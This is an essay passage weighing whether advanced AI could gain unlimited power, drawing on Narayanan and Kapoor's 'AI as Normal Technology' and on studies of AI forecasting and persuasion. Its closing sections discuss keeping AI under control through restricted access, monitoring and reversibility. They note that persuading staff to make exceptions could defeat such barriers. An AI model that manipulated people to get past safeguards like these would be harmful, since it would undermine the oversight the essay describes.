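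Experiments also take time. If a new drug takes four years to design and six to test in people, a machine that did the design work in a second would shorten the wait from ten years to six. It could save more time by choosing better candidates, so that fewer trials failed, and perhaps by simulating some of the tests. But a trial of a drug's effects over five years takes five years. A simulation could replace it only if the simulation were reliable, and showing that requires trials.

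Fixing the climate runs into limits on physical resources. By the laws of thermodynamics, any machine that separates carbon dioxide from air needs at least about 0.45 gigajoules of energy per tonne. The atmosphere contains roughly a trillion tonnes more of the gas than it did before industrialisation. Removing all of it would take at least three quarters of the energy the world uses in a year, and current technology would need more than ten times that minimum. Better engineering could therefore cut the energy needed by more than 90%, but not below the thermodynamic minimum. This is a ceiling of the kind that premise 4 rules out, although reaching it would still be a major achievement.

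### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people are powerful because of their technology, not because of exceptional brains. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate with much the same biology as ancestors who couldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and even that self-improvement might speed up research without limit, but they deny that power has to follow. A new method changes the world only after companies have built products with it and other organisations have learned to use them, which took decades with electricity and computers.

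They also compare AI with people who use AI, not just with people working alone. In chess, a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks are like this. In many other tasks, they expect that people are already close to the irreducible error. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading others to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, AI cannot far exceed human ability at planning and manipulation, two of the abilities that worry people most.

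*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a limit people have reached isn't necessarily a limit of the task. People's predictions of protein structure were stuck at about 40 per cent accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90. The reply also calls the comparison with AI-assisted people true by construction, because any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people. In chess, teams of a human and a computer beat computers on their own for years, but by about 2013 the human no longer contributed anything.

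The protein example shows that people can mistake the limits of their own ability for the limits of the task, but it doesn't show that they have done so in forecasting. A protein's chain of amino acids largely determines its shape, so there was little irreducible error in predicting it, whereas an election two years away may depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions can be tested, and researchers and tournament organisers have since gathered evidence on both.

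### The forecasting prediction

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that humans were still better than AI at forecasting world events, but projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the platform's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that there were hundreds of entrants and that AI systems also came second and fifth. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI had about caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. In a 2015 study, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead.

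The winning forecasting systems are built on language models. Some developers combine models from several companies and have them debate, and some buy data that others can't see. Developers can also give a system only the information that was available on some past date, have it forecast what happened next, and repeat this with different instructions. They can score these forecasts right away, while questions about the future can take months to settle. Human forecasters can't practice the same way because they can't forget what they already know about the past.

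These results don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software. So far, it has roughly matched the best individuals. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares tournament successes to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head tests. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on events. That is the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but when a great many people trade, the luckiest will look highly skilled even if they aren't.

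The next few years will give better evidence of whether people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. People probably are if AI scores level off near those of superforecasters, but not if the scores (lower is better) keep falling well below that level.

Power also depends on a harder kind of forecast, because someone who wants to change the world needs to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute's researchers still expect AI to trail the best superforecasters on them, pending a new test. It is also harder to train AI to make conditional forecasts, because we can only observe what followed from the choice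 somebody made.

Even excellent forecasts are worth less once everyone has them. In *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News), a co-founder of Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest buyers and expects AI to dominate the betting markets soon. When that happens, prices will already reflect the AI systems' forecasts, and a system will profit only if its forecasts are better than its rivals'.

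### The persuasion prediction

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments conducted in Britain with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Many returned for a second round after studying transcripts and practising against the AI that had beaten them.

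| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual reliably did better than AI. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

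AI was more persuasive mainly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number was closely related to how far opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, but it mattered a lot in this one.

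Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, however, was about getting people to act against their own interests, which the experiments didn't test. People lose nothing by agreeing with a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier study in which people gave up £20 for charity, because people often do that voluntarily. A superhuman score at winning agreement with a policy doesn't show how well machines would persuade someone to hand over a password or ignore a safety rule.

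The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the opinion experiments for their views again. The shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by people was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor human persuasion had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. AI was clearly superhuman at persuading people, but its lasting effect on their opinions was small. The conversations typically took a quarter of an hour, and no one was paying the participants to leave. In ordinary life, a persuader also has to find people willing to type back and forth for that long.

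A campaign could make up for this by reaching more people. A program can hold a million conversations at once and repeat them every month, which no team of debaters can do. The power this would give its owner depends on how many people would reply, whether they would trust the sender, and whether the other side was doing the same.

### Danger without unlimited power

Refuting premise 4 doesn't show that advanced AI is safe. The smallpox virus had no intelligence and was subject to every physical limit, yet it killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. *AI is Not Normal Technology* names engineered diseases as the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI could help people design them without acting on its own or improving itself. It would only need to be better than most people at a few biology tasks.

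Bostrom's argument also doesn't require unbounded power. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead over everyone else, so a system could have one while remaining far below every physical limit. A country with radar and aircraft can defeat one with cavalry, even though its weapons are far from the best that physics allows. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a self-sustaining acceleration could turn small technical leads between companies or countries into large differences in power, and leave less time to build safeguards. It would have these effects even if it later stopped.

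The benefits of AI do not depend on general ability either. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than people can, and biologists around the world use it, though it does nothing else. Curing a particular cancer would not require a machine that can do every task.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that by "normal" they did not mean to trivialise the task of adapting to AI, and that resilience is their approach to potentially catastrophic risks. They agree with Bostrom that AI will become ever more capable, but they think people can keep it from gaining dangerous amounts of power by restricting what it may access, monitoring what it does and making its actions reversible. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that such measures would work and hope instead to give the system the right goals.

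Because factors outside an AI system limit its power, these barriers could work if the system can't get around them. A laboratory can refuse to make dangerous DNA for anyone without a permit, and no amount of intelligence will produce the DNA without a laboratory. But someone could talk an employee into making an exception, so it matters a great deal whether machines can persuade people to act against their own interests, which nobody has yet measured well.
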